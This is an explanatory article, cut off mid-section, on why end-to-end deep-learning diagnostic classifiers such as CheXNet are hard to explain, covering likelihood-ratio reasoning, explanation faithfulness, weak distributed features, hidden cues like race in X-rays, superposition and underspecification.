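# Why deep-learning diagnoses are hard to explain, and what explanations can offer clinicians

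## A clinician's argument and a classifier's output

A deep-learning diagnostic model is a computer program that takes patient data, such as an X-ray or a heart tracing, and returns a diagnosis or the probability of one. Deep learning uses a network of many layers of simple arithmetic, whose numerical settings come from labelled examples rather than from rules written by an expert. Since the mid-2010s, research groups have built such models for chest X-rays, retinal photographs, skin lesions and heart rhythms, and several groups have reported accuracy at or above that of specialists. Many of the models are end-to-end classifiers, which go straight from the raw data to a diagnostic label without having to identify clinical findings first. By contrast, MYCIN, a 1970s research program for bloodstream infections, applied rules that its designers had written by hand, and it could list the rules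 that had contributed to a diagnosis. End-to-end classifiers can't produce such a list, so clinicians and computer scientists often call them black boxes. Researchers in the field of explainable AI try to recover or supply the missing reasons.

### The clinician's reading

Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, asked 553 primary care practitioners in the United States about a 35-year-old woman who smokes and has had five days of fatigue, worsening breathlessness and a cough that brings up phlegm. Her temperature has reached 38.9°C, her heart rate is 105, and her breath sounds are faint on the lower right side. Suppose her chest X-ray shows a white patch in the same place.

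A clinician who reads the patch as pneumonia can give an argument for it. Dark branching lines run through the white area. They are an air bronchogram, which appears when the airways still hold air but the air sacs around them have filled with something else. Infection is only one possible cause. *Chest imaging using signs, symbols, and naturalistic images* (Chiarenza, Esposto Ultimo and colleagues, 2019) also lists fluid from heart failure, bleeding, dead tissue after a blocked artery and some forms of lung collapse. The heart is of normal size, which makes heart failure less likely. The diaphragm and the fissures between the lobes sit where they should, so the lung has not lost volume. *Pulmonary nodules and pneumonia*, a German-language diagnostic guideline, uses loss of volume to tell collapse from pneumonia. The right edge of the heart is sharp, and an infection in the middle lobe would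 have blurred it, so this one is in the lower lobe, where the breath sounds are faint. Pneumonia accounts for more of these findings, along with the fever and the cough, than any other diagnosis does.

A colleague who doubts the diagnosis can dispute specific parts of the argument. She may think that a fissure is out of place after all, which would make collapse plausible again, or that the patch is too small to count. Some findings have published criteria. For children's X-rays in epidemiological studies, *Preliminary report from the World Health Organisation Chest Radiography in Epidemiological Studies* gives clarified World Health Organization definitions, which require an opacity at least as wide as a rib and the neighbouring rib space. The first clinician can also say in advance what would change her mind. Chiarenza and colleagues note that doctors may begin to suspect a tumour if the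 patch is still there after several weeks of antibiotics.

The clinician can calculate how far the X-ray should change her estimate. The likelihood ratio of a finding is how much more often it occurs in patients with a disease than in patients without it. She converts the probability of disease into odds (25% is odds of 1 to 3, or 0.33), multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, and converts the result back into a probability. Drawing on the research literature, Morgan and colleagues put this woman's chance of pneumonia before the X-ray at 25–42%, and the likelihood ratio of a positive chest X-ray at 2.57. If the starting probability is 25%, a positive X-ray raises the odds from 0.33 to 0.86, a probability of 46%; if it is 42%, the probability rises to 65%. The gain is modest, and Kallner (2017), in *Bayes’ theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values*, notes that a test commonly needs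 a ratio of 3 or more to count towards a positive diagnosis. A bedside sign can be as informative as the X-ray. Htun, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Clinical features for diagnosis of pneumonia among adults in primary care setting*, pooled earlier studies and found a ratio of 3.47 for breathing at 20 or more breaths a minute, though with a wide margin of error (1.46 to 7.23).

The practitioners in the survey gave much higher figures.

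| Chance of pneumonia | From the evidence | Practitioners' median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the X-ray | 25–42% | 80% |
| After a positive X-ray | 46–65% | 95% |
| After a negative X-ray | 10–19% | 50% |

Most of the error came from the practitioners' estimates before the X-ray, but they also gave a positive X-ray nearly twice the weight it deserves, corresponding to a likelihood ratio of 4.8. Almost three quarters would have prescribed antibiotics even after a negative X-ray. About half the practitioners were still in residency, but the fully qualified physicians did no better on this case.

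A clinician's account of her own reasoning can be incomplete. She names the findings but not the weight she gives to each, and that weight may be wrong. She also cannot say exactly how she recognised a patch. But she does make separate claims about the patient's chest, and each is true or false regardless of how she reached it.

### From pixels to 0.87

An end-to-end classifier given the same X-ray returns "pneumonia, 0.87". *CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) described an early and influential model of this kind, with a design simple enough to follow from input to output.

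Software first shrinks the X-ray to a grid of 224 by 224 pixels, about 50,000 brightness values. A layer of the network takes a small patch of the grid, multiplies each value by a number called a weight, and adds up the products. It repeats this across the whole image with the same weights, and the result is a map of where a certain pattern of light and dark is strong. Each layer holds many such sets of weights and so produces many maps. The next layer does the same to the maps that the layers before it produced. Between layers a simple non-linear step, such as replacing negative totals with zero, keeps the whole stack from collapsing into one large weighted sum. CheXNet has 121 layers. At the end a last weighted sum turns the final maps into a single number, *z*, and a fixed formula squeezes *z* into the range from 0 to 1:

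*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

A *z* of 0 gives 0.5, and a *z* of 1.9 gives 0.87.

The several million weights come from training. Rajpurkar and colleagues used 98,637 X-rays, each labeled 1 for pneumonia or 0 for no pneumonia. For every image, the training program compares the output *p* with the label and computes a penalty called the loss, which is −log *p* if the label is 1 and −log(1 − *p*) if it is 0. An output of 0.87 gives a loss of 0.14 when the label is 1 and 2.04, about fifteen times as much, when the label is 0. The program then uses calculus to find which way a small change in each weight would lower the loss, and adjusts all the weights slightly in those directions. It repeats this with sixteen images at a time. The researchers keep the version with the lowest loss on a separate set of patients.

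No one tells the network what to look for. In earlier machine learning, as *Deep Learning in Alzheimer's Disease* points out, experts often helped choose which measurements to take from an image. In deep learning, training shapes the features (any measurable properties of the input, or internal quantities computed from it) to lower the loss.

The classifier learns a single association, between input and label, in the sense that its training loss depends only on its output and the label, however complicated its internal arithmetic. The loss has no term for consolidation, heart size or reduced lung volume. Two networks that give the same outputs on the training images have the same loss, even if only one of them contains a quantity that tracks air bronchograms. A network may well develop an internal representation of such a finding, but training does not require it to, and nothing marks where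 in the network that representation is.

The labels make the association narrower than it looks. CheXNet's training labels came from software that searched radiologists' written reports for the names of diseases, so a 1 means that the software found pneumonia in the report. Every other image is labelled 0, whether it shows heart failure, a collapsed lobe or a healthy chest, so the classifier treats the alternatives that the clinician ruled out one by one as a single class. It also doesn't use the fever or the cough, because it takes only the image. Rajpurkar and colleagues also built a version with fourteen outputs, one of which is "consolidation". But the same last layer computes the consolidation and pneumonia scores separately, so a radiologist who disagrees with the first has not found a fault in the reasoning behind the second.

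Richens, Lee and Johri (2020), in *Improving the accuracy of medical diagnosis with causal machine learning*, argue that association is the wrong target for diagnosis. A doctor looks for the disease that is causing the symptoms, they say, whereas an associative model ranks diseases by how probable they are given the symptoms. For example, an elderly smoker with chest pain, nausea and fatigue may well have emphysema, because many elderly smokers do, but emphysema is unlikely to be causing those symptoms. They tested the idea on 1,671 written cases. Ranking diseases by probability gave 72.5% accuracy, about the same as the average of 44 doctors (71.4%). Using the same disease model to rank diseases by how far curing them would make the symptoms go away raised accuracy to 77.3%. That ranking relied on a hand-built map of named diseases and symptoms. An end-to-end image classifier has no such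 map, so it can't rank diseases in the same way.

### What the number means, and what it justifies

The usual measure of a classifier's performance is its AUC, the chance that it scores a random diseased patient above a random healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. CheXNet's AUC for pneumonia was 0.768, so in about 77 of 100 such pairs the X-ray with the pneumonia label got the higher score. In the same paper, Rajpurkar and colleagues reported that CheXNet beat the average of four radiologists on 420 images. For that comparison they used a different measure and took the radiologists' own readings as the standard.

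AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients. A model can rank them well while its 0.87 means something quite different from an 87% chance of disease, as CheXNet's training shows. Pneumonia was rare in the data, so Rajpurkar and colleagues weighted the loss to make the pneumonia images count, in total, as much as all the others. A network that fitted this loss perfectly would give the probability of pneumonia in an imaginary population where half of all X-rays carry that label. The odds of pneumonia before the X-ray would then be 1, so the odds after it, 0.87 divided by 0.13, or about 6.7, would equal the likelihood ratio of the whole image. Real networks fit imperfectly, but the calculation shows that the output doesn't account for how likely pneumonia was before the X-ray.

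A likelihood ratio of 6.7 raises the feverish woman's chance of pneumonia from 25–42% to 69–83%. Among the 718 outpatients in *External validation of risk scores and multivariate models*, a study of scoring rules for pneumonia, only 4% had the disease. If the likelihood ratio is the same in such a group, a score of 0.87 gives the average outpatient a chance of about 22%. By the study's thresholds, a doctor need not test further when the probability is below 10%, and treatment is warranted when it is above 40%. The same score therefore supports antibiotics for the woman but only more tests for the average outpatient.

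Explaining an output is different from justifying a recommendation, though people often confuse the two. An explanation identifies what caused the output: the pixels, the weights, and the training data that shaped the weights. A justification gives reasons for acting on the recommendation, which depend on how reliable the score is in patients like this one, how likely the disease was beforehand, and what harm treatment and delay could each do. If the woman and the outpatient had identical X-rays, the explanation of the 0.87 would be the same for both, but the justified action would still differ. A recommendation may also be justified even when the output can't be explained, and some philosophers and doctors argue that medicine already accepts treatments on those terms. A complete and correct explanation could also show that the 0.87 came from something unrelated to the patient's lungs, which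 would be a reason not to act.

### Kinds of explanation

Suppose the hospital adds a second program that prints a sentence under each score, and under this one it prints "right lower lobe consolidation with air bronchogram". The program has learned from radiologists' reports to write what a radiologist would write. Its sentence may describe the X-ray correctly without describing how the classifier reached its score. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, give the standard terms for this difference. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it correctly describes how the model reached its output. They use a similar text generator as their example of plausibility with no guarantee of faithfulness, and they suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when someone must rely on it to make a serious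 decision.

A clinician cannot tell by careful reading whether an explanation matches the network's workings, because anyone who could would already understand the network and would not need the explanation. Better decisions don't show that an explanation is accurate either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers that came with highlighted punctuation and would make fewer mistakes, although the highlighting had nothing to do with how the model worked.

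Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly. They may delete the part of the input that an explanation marks as important and see whether the output changes, or check that two nearly identical inputs with the same output get similar explanations. These tests are better at detecting unfaithful explanations than at confirming faithful ones. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation simpler than the model can be faithful in every case, and they propose asking how faithful a method is for particular models and inputs. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis largely about measuring faithfulness, still describes this measurement as an open problem because the available tests make different assumptions and can give conflicting results.

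*Shallow and deep learning classifiers in medical image analysis* separates local explanations, which concern the result for one patient, from global ones, which concern what drives the model's outputs in general. The doctor treating the woman wants a local explanation, while a hospital deciding whether to buy the software has more use for a global one. Neither can replace the other, because a feature that matters little on average may have decided the woman's case.

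A post hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after the model is trained. One example is the heat map that Rajpurkar and colleagues laid over each X-ray to colour the areas that contributed most to the score. *Machine learning and AI for cancer research and care* cautions that widely used post hoc techniques only approximate the model's decision process and can be unstable or misleading. An inherently interpretable model needs no separate method, because a person can read the steps of its computation. For example, a pneumonia score might add a fixed number of points each for fever, fast breathing and faint breath sounds. A clinician can use the list of points to see how the whole model works, and the woman's own points to see why she got her result.

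Nobody needs to test whether the explanation of a sum of that size is faithful, because the explanation is the computation. For larger models, Jacovi and Goldberg advise treating "inherently interpretable" as a claim that still needs proof. Their example is attention, a component of many language networks that assigns a visible weight to each word of the input. Researchers had treated those weights as a built-in explanation until several studies in 2019 cast doubt on whether the weights showed what the networks relied on.

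## How many weak associations add up to one diagnosis

A pneumonia score with three parts is easy to read. An end-to-end classifier also finishes with a sum, but that sum can have thousands of terms, each of which may be too small to mean anything to a clinician.

### Three findings or 2,050 features

Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of pneumonia, or odds of 1 to 9, before anyone examines her. She has three findings, with likelihood ratios of 5, 4 and 3. Together they multiply the odds by 60, from 0.11 to 6.7, and raise the probability to 87%.

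Now suppose that a program measures 2,050 features of her X-ray instead, and that each has a likelihood ratio of only 1.002. If 1,000 people in a healthy group have one of these features, then 1,002 people in an equally large group with pneumonia have it, so nobody would discover it by looking at X-rays. But multiplying all 2,050 ratios together also gives about 60, so the probability is again 87%.

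Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, which is the form a network's last layer uses. The log-odds after the evidence equal the log-odds before it plus the logarithm of each likelihood ratio:

three findings: −2.20 + 1.61 + 1.39 + 1.10 = 1.90

2,050 features: −2.20 + 2,050 × 0.002 = 1.90

The 1.90 corresponds to CheXNet's *z*, and gives the same 0.87.

If a colleague rejects the strongest finding and leaves it out of the calculation, the probability falls from 87% to 57%. Leaving out ten of the weak features lowers it only to 86.7%, and she would have to leave out about 800 to reach 57%. A list of all 2,050 features and their weights would be a complete and faithful explanation, but no single feature on it would be worth disputing, because each one barely changes the probability.

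In real patients, some weak features point towards pneumonia and others point away from it. Suppose each feature points towards pneumonia in 50.05% of sick patients and 49.95% of healthy ones, again a ratio of 1.002, and away from it in the rest of each group. A typical sick patient would then need about two million features before those pointing towards pneumonia outnumbered the others by 2,050. A practical classifier therefore needs somewhat stronger features, though they can still be very weak.

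### Independence, and what happens without it

Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only if the findings are independent of one another among the sick and, separately, among the healthy. Fever and a fast pulse are not independent, because fever speeds up the heart, so multiplying their full likelihood ratios counts part of the same evidence twice. As an extreme case, suppose the 2,050 features are really 205 features, each measured ten times. The true combined likelihood ratio is then about 1.5, and the patient's chance of pneumonia is 14% rather than 87%.

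A network can avoid this mistake because training adjusts all the weights together. Ten copies of a feature can end up sharing the weight that a single copy would get. But any split of that weight among the copies gives the same output, so the weights don't show which copy is the reason for it.

The same arithmetic applies to a whole population. Imagine a feature whose values follow a bell curve in both groups, with an average that is 0.05 standard deviations higher in the sick. (The standard deviation measures how widely values spread around their average.) The two curves overlap almost completely. For bell curves of equal width whose averages lie *d* standard deviations apart,

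AUC = Φ(*d* / √2)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point *x* standard deviations above its average. A *d* of 0.05 gives an AUC of 0.51, barely better than guessing. Now add up 2,500 independent features of this kind. The distance between the averages grows 2,500-fold, but much of the random variation cancels out, so the spread grows only 50-fold (the square root of 2,500). The sum therefore has a *d* of 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 and an AUC of 0.96. Removing ten features changes this by less than 0.001, and removing half of them still leaves 0.89.

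This result also depends on the features being almost uncorrelated within each group. If every pair has a correlation of just 0.01, the AUC of the sum falls to 0.64, and adding more features of the same kind would not raise it. A network can sometimes avoid this limit by measuring what the features share. For instance, if a strong X-ray exposure shifts them all, training may give a negative weight to a measure of exposure. Although that measure is not associated with disease, subtracting it cancels the shared error.

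### Evidence from everyday photographs

The arithmetic shows only that a classifier could work this way. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) built networks called BagNets, which can only add up local evidence, and compared them with ordinary networks. They trained the BagNets on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. A BagNet computes 2,048 features from each small patch of a photograph, converts them into a score for every category, and averages the scores over all the patches. It ignores where a patch lies and what lies next to it, so a picture of five loose wheels can get a higher score for "bicycle" than a picture of an actual bicycle.

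Using patches of 33 by 33 pixels, each about 2% of the picture, the BagNet included the correct category in its top five guesses 87.6% of the time. Because the score is a plain average across patches, the researchers could trace each answer back to them. Much of the evidence for "flamingo" came from the bird's beak. For the tench, a large fish, the evidence often came from human fingers against a greenish background, because people in the photographs tend to hold the fish up as a trophy.

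Ordinary networks can combine distant parts of an image, so Brendel and Bethge tested how much they do. They scrambled photographs to destroy the overall shapes but keep the local textures. People found the scrambled versions much harder, but the accuracy of VGG-16, a widely used network, fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. They also masked patches one at a time and then all together. If a network only adds up evidence from each patch, the effects of masking the patches separately add up to the effect of masking them all. VGG-16 came close to this for parts of the image more than 30 pixels apart. Brendel and Bethge concluded that the networks of the time relied on "a large number of relatively weak and local statistical regularities". They also found that distant parts interacted more in deeper and more accurate networks. CheXNet is much deeper than VGG-16, so a simple sum of patches probably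 describes it less well.

People can see the patches a BagNet uses, but Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that networks also use features people cannot perceive. They call a feature useful if its value correlates with the label, and non-robust if a very small, carefully chosen change to the image can destroy or reverse that correlation. They point out that standard training rewards only usefulness, so it does not favor an animal's ears over an equally predictive pattern that looks like noise.

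To test this, they took small photographs in ten categories. They altered each one, too slightly for a person to notice, until a trained network assigned it to a randomly chosen category, then gave it that label. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network only on these pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. It was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a network trained on the original pictures. In a harder version, they gave every picture of a dog the same wrong label, and likewise for the other categories, so that the visible features consistently pointed to the wrong answer. A network trained on these pictures still reached 43.7%, which it could only have learned to do from the changes that people can't see.

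Ilyas and colleagues accept that some alterations fool a network without using any predictive feature. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", blind spots in one set of weights, and distinguishes them from alterations that use real features of the data. The line between visible and invisible features is also not completely sharp. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes tests in which people agreed with the network's labels for two kinds of adversarial image well above chance. But the 2019 experiment shows that imperceptible features can be predictive, at least in photographs. Ilyas and colleagues infer that as long as a network relies on such features, nobody can expect explanations that are both meaningful to people and faithful to the network.

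### Race from X-rays

Medical images also hold information that specialists don't see. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, using three large American collections. Radiologists widely assume this is almost impossible. The networks reached AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99 for Asian, Black and White patients, and at least 0.91 on X-rays from a collection not used to train them. Other networks reached 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms. The researchers treat race as a social category, not a biological one, so it was unclear what in the body or the image the networks could be using.

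The researchers tried to identify the cues by elimination. In some tests, they predicted race from facts about the patients that might differ between groups, without using the image. In others, they altered or selected images to remove a possible cue.

| Test | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index, no image | 0.52–0.55 |
| Breast density and age, no image | 0.61 |
| Disease labels, no image | 0.52–0.61 |
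| Age, sex, disease and body build together, no image | 0.64–0.65 |
| Dimming the brightest pixels, to hide dense bone | 0.94–0.96 |
| Only X-rays with no abnormal finding | 0.91–0.95 |
| Training on data with an equal distribution of disease | 0.75 |
| Adding noise to the X-rays | 0.74–0.80 |
| Blurring the X-rays | 0.64–0.72 |
| Covering the region that a heat map marked | 0.67 or more |

None of the facts about the patients came close to matching the image. The 0.75 after equalising disease is harder to dismiss, and may mean that disease contributes more than the labels alone suggest. But balancing a dataset usually means discarding part of it, and a smaller training set could also lower the figure.

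The results for noisy, blurred and covered X-rays are also hard to interpret. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), the preprint of the same study, reports that they came from networks trained on intact images. A lower AUC could therefore mean that the researchers had removed a cue, or only that the network had not been trained on images like these. Training a new network on the altered images is a better test of whether they still contain the information, and they usually did. When the researchers filtered out the broad shapes and left only fine texture, new networks still performed well on images that the radiologists on the team could no longer recognise as X-rays. Shrinking the X-rays to 160 by 160 pixels left the AUC above 0.95, and even at 4 by 4 pixels it was better than chance.

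Banerjee and colleagues also divided each X-ray into a grid of nine squares and trained networks to tell White patients from all others. With any one square removed, the AUC was 0.90 or 0.91. With only one square, it was 0.87 or 0.88 for the top row, 0.81 or 0.82 for the middle row and 0.60 to 0.75 for the bottom row. The information is therefore spread across most of the image. If the squares had carried independent evidence, the bell-curve formula implies that any eight of them together would have reached about 0.99. They reached 0.91 at most, so their evidence must largely overlap.

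Gichoya and colleagues could still predict race when all the images came from a single hospital or a single type of equipment, and they argued that local differences in how hospitals take X-rays could not explain the result. Later work has attributed more of the result to how images are taken. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, report that Burns and colleagues (2023) identified race from a count of the pixels in each shade of grey, with all the anatomy discarded. They also report that Lotter (2024) showed a large contribution from technical settings, such as the patient's position relative to the X-ray beam. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RadDiff*, used vision-language models to describe how groups of X-rays differ, and also attribute race prediction to how the images were taken rather than to anatomy. Their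 evidence is weaker, because their method ranked the right description first in only 47% of its own benchmark cases. In heart ultrasound, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that race prediction was less accurate, carried over poorly between institutions and seemed to work through known differences between the patient groups.

Networks can be trained to predict race, but this doesn't show that a diagnostic classifier uses race. To look for traces of race in a diagnostic network, researchers freeze the network and train only a new last layer to predict race from its internal features. Banerjee and colleagues got an AUC of 0.86 for Black patients from a network trained to detect disease. *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques* reports 0.79 to 0.83 for networks trained to measure breast density.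 Sutariya and Petersen, who used only frontal X-rays and took several other precautions against bias, got 0.64. Cropping the X-rays to the lungs didn't change the AUC on the collection they had trained on, but on another it lowered the AUC from 0.62 to 0.59 with hardly any loss of diagnostic accuracy.

A clear trace of race in a network may have no influence on its diagnosis. Sutariya and Petersen note that Glocker and colleagues found about as much racial information in diagnostic networks as in a network trained on everyday photographs, which suggests that learning to detect disease had added little. Scores can still differ between groups. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) compared 299 chest X-ray models on data from two hospitals. None ranked patients significantly better in one racial group than in another, but with the same cut-off for everyone, the rate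 of false alarms differed significantly by race in 259 of the models at one hospital and 140 at the other.

### Sex from retinal photographs

A photograph of the retina shows the blood vessels, the optic disc (where the nerve leaves the eye) and the macula (which provides sharp central vision and has the fovea at its centre). Ophthalmologists can't normally tell a patient's sex from such a photograph. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained networks on photographs from 284,335 patients. The networks predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97 in both test groups, which had 12,026 and 999 patients.

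To find what the predictions were based on, the researchers trained smaller networks that produce attention maps, which highlight parts of the image. Ophthalmologists inspected the maps for 100 photographs without knowing what each network predicted. The maps for sex mainly highlighted the optic disc. These maps are only indirect evidence about the networks that reached 0.97, because the smaller networks were less accurate.

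Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, noted that nobody had yet replicated the result. Similar findings followed in 2021, with lower figures. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, reached an AUC of 0.93. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* gives their accuracy as 86.5%, falling to 78.6% in external validation. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild*, studied a mixed group of clinic patients and reached AUCs of 0.80 from photographs and 0.90 from three-dimensional retinal scans.

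These studies highlight different parts of the retina. A table in *Application of Deep Learning to Retinal-Image-Based Oculomics for Evaluation of Systemic Health* lists the optic disc and vessels for two of them, and adds the fovea for Korot and colleagues. *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery* (2023) describes a study that used a BagNet to predict sex, in which the optic disc mostly supplied evidence for "male" and the macula for "female". Because a BagNet's map is part of its computation, this finding is firmer than one based on an attention map from a separate network. However, the map doesn't identify which features in those regions are the evidence.

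Other researchers tried to predict sex from named anatomical measurements. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* reports that the angles of the vessels, the position and shape of the optic disc and the colour around it together gave an AUC of 0.78 in young adults. Women's retinas had a more oval disc and more green and blue, and one of the upper arteries ran closer to the fovea. Part of the answer therefore seems to be ordinary anatomical differences, several of which have to be combined. The gap between 0.78 and 0.97 is wide, although it isn't an exact measure of what is missing because the figures come from different populations. In March 2026 *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* still described the features behind the prediction as elusive, even after heat maps and quantitative analysis.

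### Strong cues and interactions

Some classifiers depend on a few strong cues instead of thousands of weak ones. If most of the pneumonia X-rays in a training set carried the same metal marker, that marker could outweigh everything visible in the lungs. Researchers call such a cue a shortcut. Other strong cues are already known in the medical literature. For example, *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) found that widened retinal veins were associated with a higher predicted probability of smoking, and narrowed small arteries with a higher predicted probability of raised blood pressure. A clinician can check such a familiar cue, and removing it may change the output as much as rejecting the strongest of three findings would change a diagnosis.

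The effect of one feature can also depend on another. A wide heart shadow suggests an enlarged heart, but less so if the X-ray beam entered from the front, because that view magnifies the heart. In an extreme case, two features are each present in half of the sick and half of the healthy, so each alone has a likelihood ratio of 1. But if the sick always have both or neither, and the healthy always have exactly one, the pair identifies the disease without error. Nobody can say how much each feature contributed to that result. A deep network can build many such combinations before its final sum. The internal quantities it adds up also needn't correspond one to one with features, a complication known as superposition.

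### Association and cause

A likelihood ratio does not show whether a feature is a cause of the disease, an effect of it, or neither. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are old, and pneumonia affects 20% of the old and 5% of the young. Calcium in the wall of the aorta, which is visible on an X-ray, is present in 60% of the old and 10% of the young, and has no effect on the lungs. Its likelihood ratio for pneumonia is still about 1.5 because both are more common in the old, but within each age group the ratio is exactly 1.

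Calcium is a reasonable substitute for the patient's age when a classifier takes only the X-ray, and using it makes the predictions more accurate. But a doctor may have already allowed for age in her own estimate. If she then multiplies her odds by the evidence in the classifier's score, she counts age twice, and she can't tell from the score that she has done so.

Associations that don't rest on a stable cause can also differ between groups of patients. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* found that its network was more likely to predict "male" when the vessels of the choroid, the layer behind the retina, were easier to see. Earlier research had suggested the opposite. The study's expert panel suspected a peculiarity of the dataset, such as how short-sightedness or eye pigment was distributed among its men and women. If the panel is right, an explanation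 that named the visible vessels would be faithful, because they did help to cause the network's output, but it wouldn't show that men's choroidal vessels are generally easier to see.

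## What can be read from a network's internals

A researcher who wants to say which features lie behind a score has to find them inside the network. Anyone with a copy of CheXNet can print its several million weights, run one patient's X-ray through it and record every number it computes to produce the score of 0.87. This record fully accounts for the arithmetic, but it contains only the values of units (the internal quantities that each layer computes) and the weights that connect them. A clinician can learn something from a unit's value of 1.3 and weight of −0.02 only if she knows what that unit responds to.

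Some units respond to one recognisable thing. Others are "polysemantic", meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, as *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes. A single clinical notion can also be spread over many units, which researchers call a distributed representation. The researchers who looked for traces of race in diagnostic networks, for example, had no single "race unit" to look up.

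In some layers, there is no special reason to look for meaning in individual units. Elhage and colleagues point out that if no non-linear step acts on the units one by one, someone could scramble a layer's values with a reversible linear formula and build the reverse formula into the next layer's weights. Each unit would then respond to something different, but every patient would get the same score as before.

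### Three features in two units

In superposition, a network stores more features than it has units. Suppose a layer with two units has to record three findings: an air bronchogram, a pacemaker and a healed rib fracture. If the two units are the axes of a graph, each finding can be an arrow of length 1 from the origin, with the arrows 120 degrees apart. The layer represents an X-ray with several findings as the sum of their arrows.

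To recover a finding, the next layer multiplies each unit's value by the matching coordinate of that finding's arrow, adds the two products, and sets the total to zero if it is negative.

| Findings on the X-ray | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Bronchogram, read back | Pacemaker, read back | Fracture, read back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bronchogram | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Pacemaker | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
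| Fracture | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Bronchogram and pacemaker | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one finding is present, the next layer recovers it perfectly. But unit 1 responds to all three findings, and a value of −0.5 there could mean a pacemaker or a fracture. The pacemaker is also spread over both units. The next layer makes errors only when findings coincide. It recovers two coinciding findings at half strength each, and it cannot distinguish an X-ray with all three from one with none. If each finding is present in 1% of X-rays, independently of the others, two or more coincide in only about 3 X-rays in 10,000, so these errors are rare.

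Elhage and colleagues showed that networks can learn such arrangements without being designed to. They trained very small networks to compress five artificial features into two units and then recover them. When the features were usually present, the networks kept the two most important and dropped the rest. As the features became rarer, the networks stored more of them, at overlapping angles. Networks without the final non-linear step never did this. The researchers caution that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. Medical images do meet the main condition, rarity, because most findings are absent from most patients. A layer with hundreds of units also has room for a great many directions that are almost at right angles and so barely interfere with each other.

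### Equally accurate networks with different reasons

Even a perfect reading of the units would describe only one of the networks that the same training procedure could have produced. Training starts from random weights and usually takes the images in random order, and a number called the random seed fixes both. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many networks that do about equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. They compare it to a system with more unknowns than equations, which has many solutions.

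Suppose the X-ray detector at the training hospital adds a faint grain to white areas, so a white patch in the lung always comes with grain. One network gives the patch a weight of 2 and the grain a weight of 0, and another gives the patch 0 and the grain 2. If both start from a *z* of −1, both return 0.73 for every patient with a patch, and no test at that hospital can distinguish them. At a hospital whose detector adds no grain, the first network still returns 0.73 for a patient with a patch, but the second returns 0.27.

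D'Amour and colleagues looked for this effect in working systems, including networks that read retinal photographs and photographs of skin conditions. They trained copies that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the seed, then ran stress tests of behaviour that an ordinary accuracy test does not cover. They tested the retinal networks on images from a type of camera absent from the training data, and compared the skin networks' performance across skin types. Copies that had done about equally well on the ordinary test diverged on the stress tests. If a flaw in the training data had forced every network to rely on the same misleading feature, all the copies would have failed in the same way. The differences between copies suggest instead that the training data did not fully determine what the networks learned.

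A more recent pathology study, *EXPOSE* (Witte, Lennartz and colleagues, 2026), shows a similar pattern, although its researchers were studying something else. They predicted from images of prostate tissue whether a patient's cancer would return within five years. For their baseline, they trained a single layer of weights on top of a frozen network five times, with different seeds. The standard deviation of the AUC across the five runs was 0.003 both on tissue prepared and scanned as in training and on the same tissue from a second scanner. On four sets with other differences in preparation or scanning, it was 0.006 to 0.015. Those four sets are smaller, which may account for part of the extra variation, and five runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation.

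The reason for a result may therefore come from one training run rather than from the disease. If both networks in the example above give a patient 0.73, the faithful explanation is the patch for the first network and the grain for the second, even though the patient, the training data and the measured accuracy are the same. When a supplier retrains its software, an explanation that was correct last month may no longer be correct for the same X-ray. A feature that appears in every run is better evidence about the disease, although it could still reflect a peculiarity of the data that all the runs shared.

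### How a sparse autoencoder works

Since about 2023, researchers have tried to undo superposition with a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that they train on the internal values of the one they want to study. The network under study does not change. The basic procedure has five steps:

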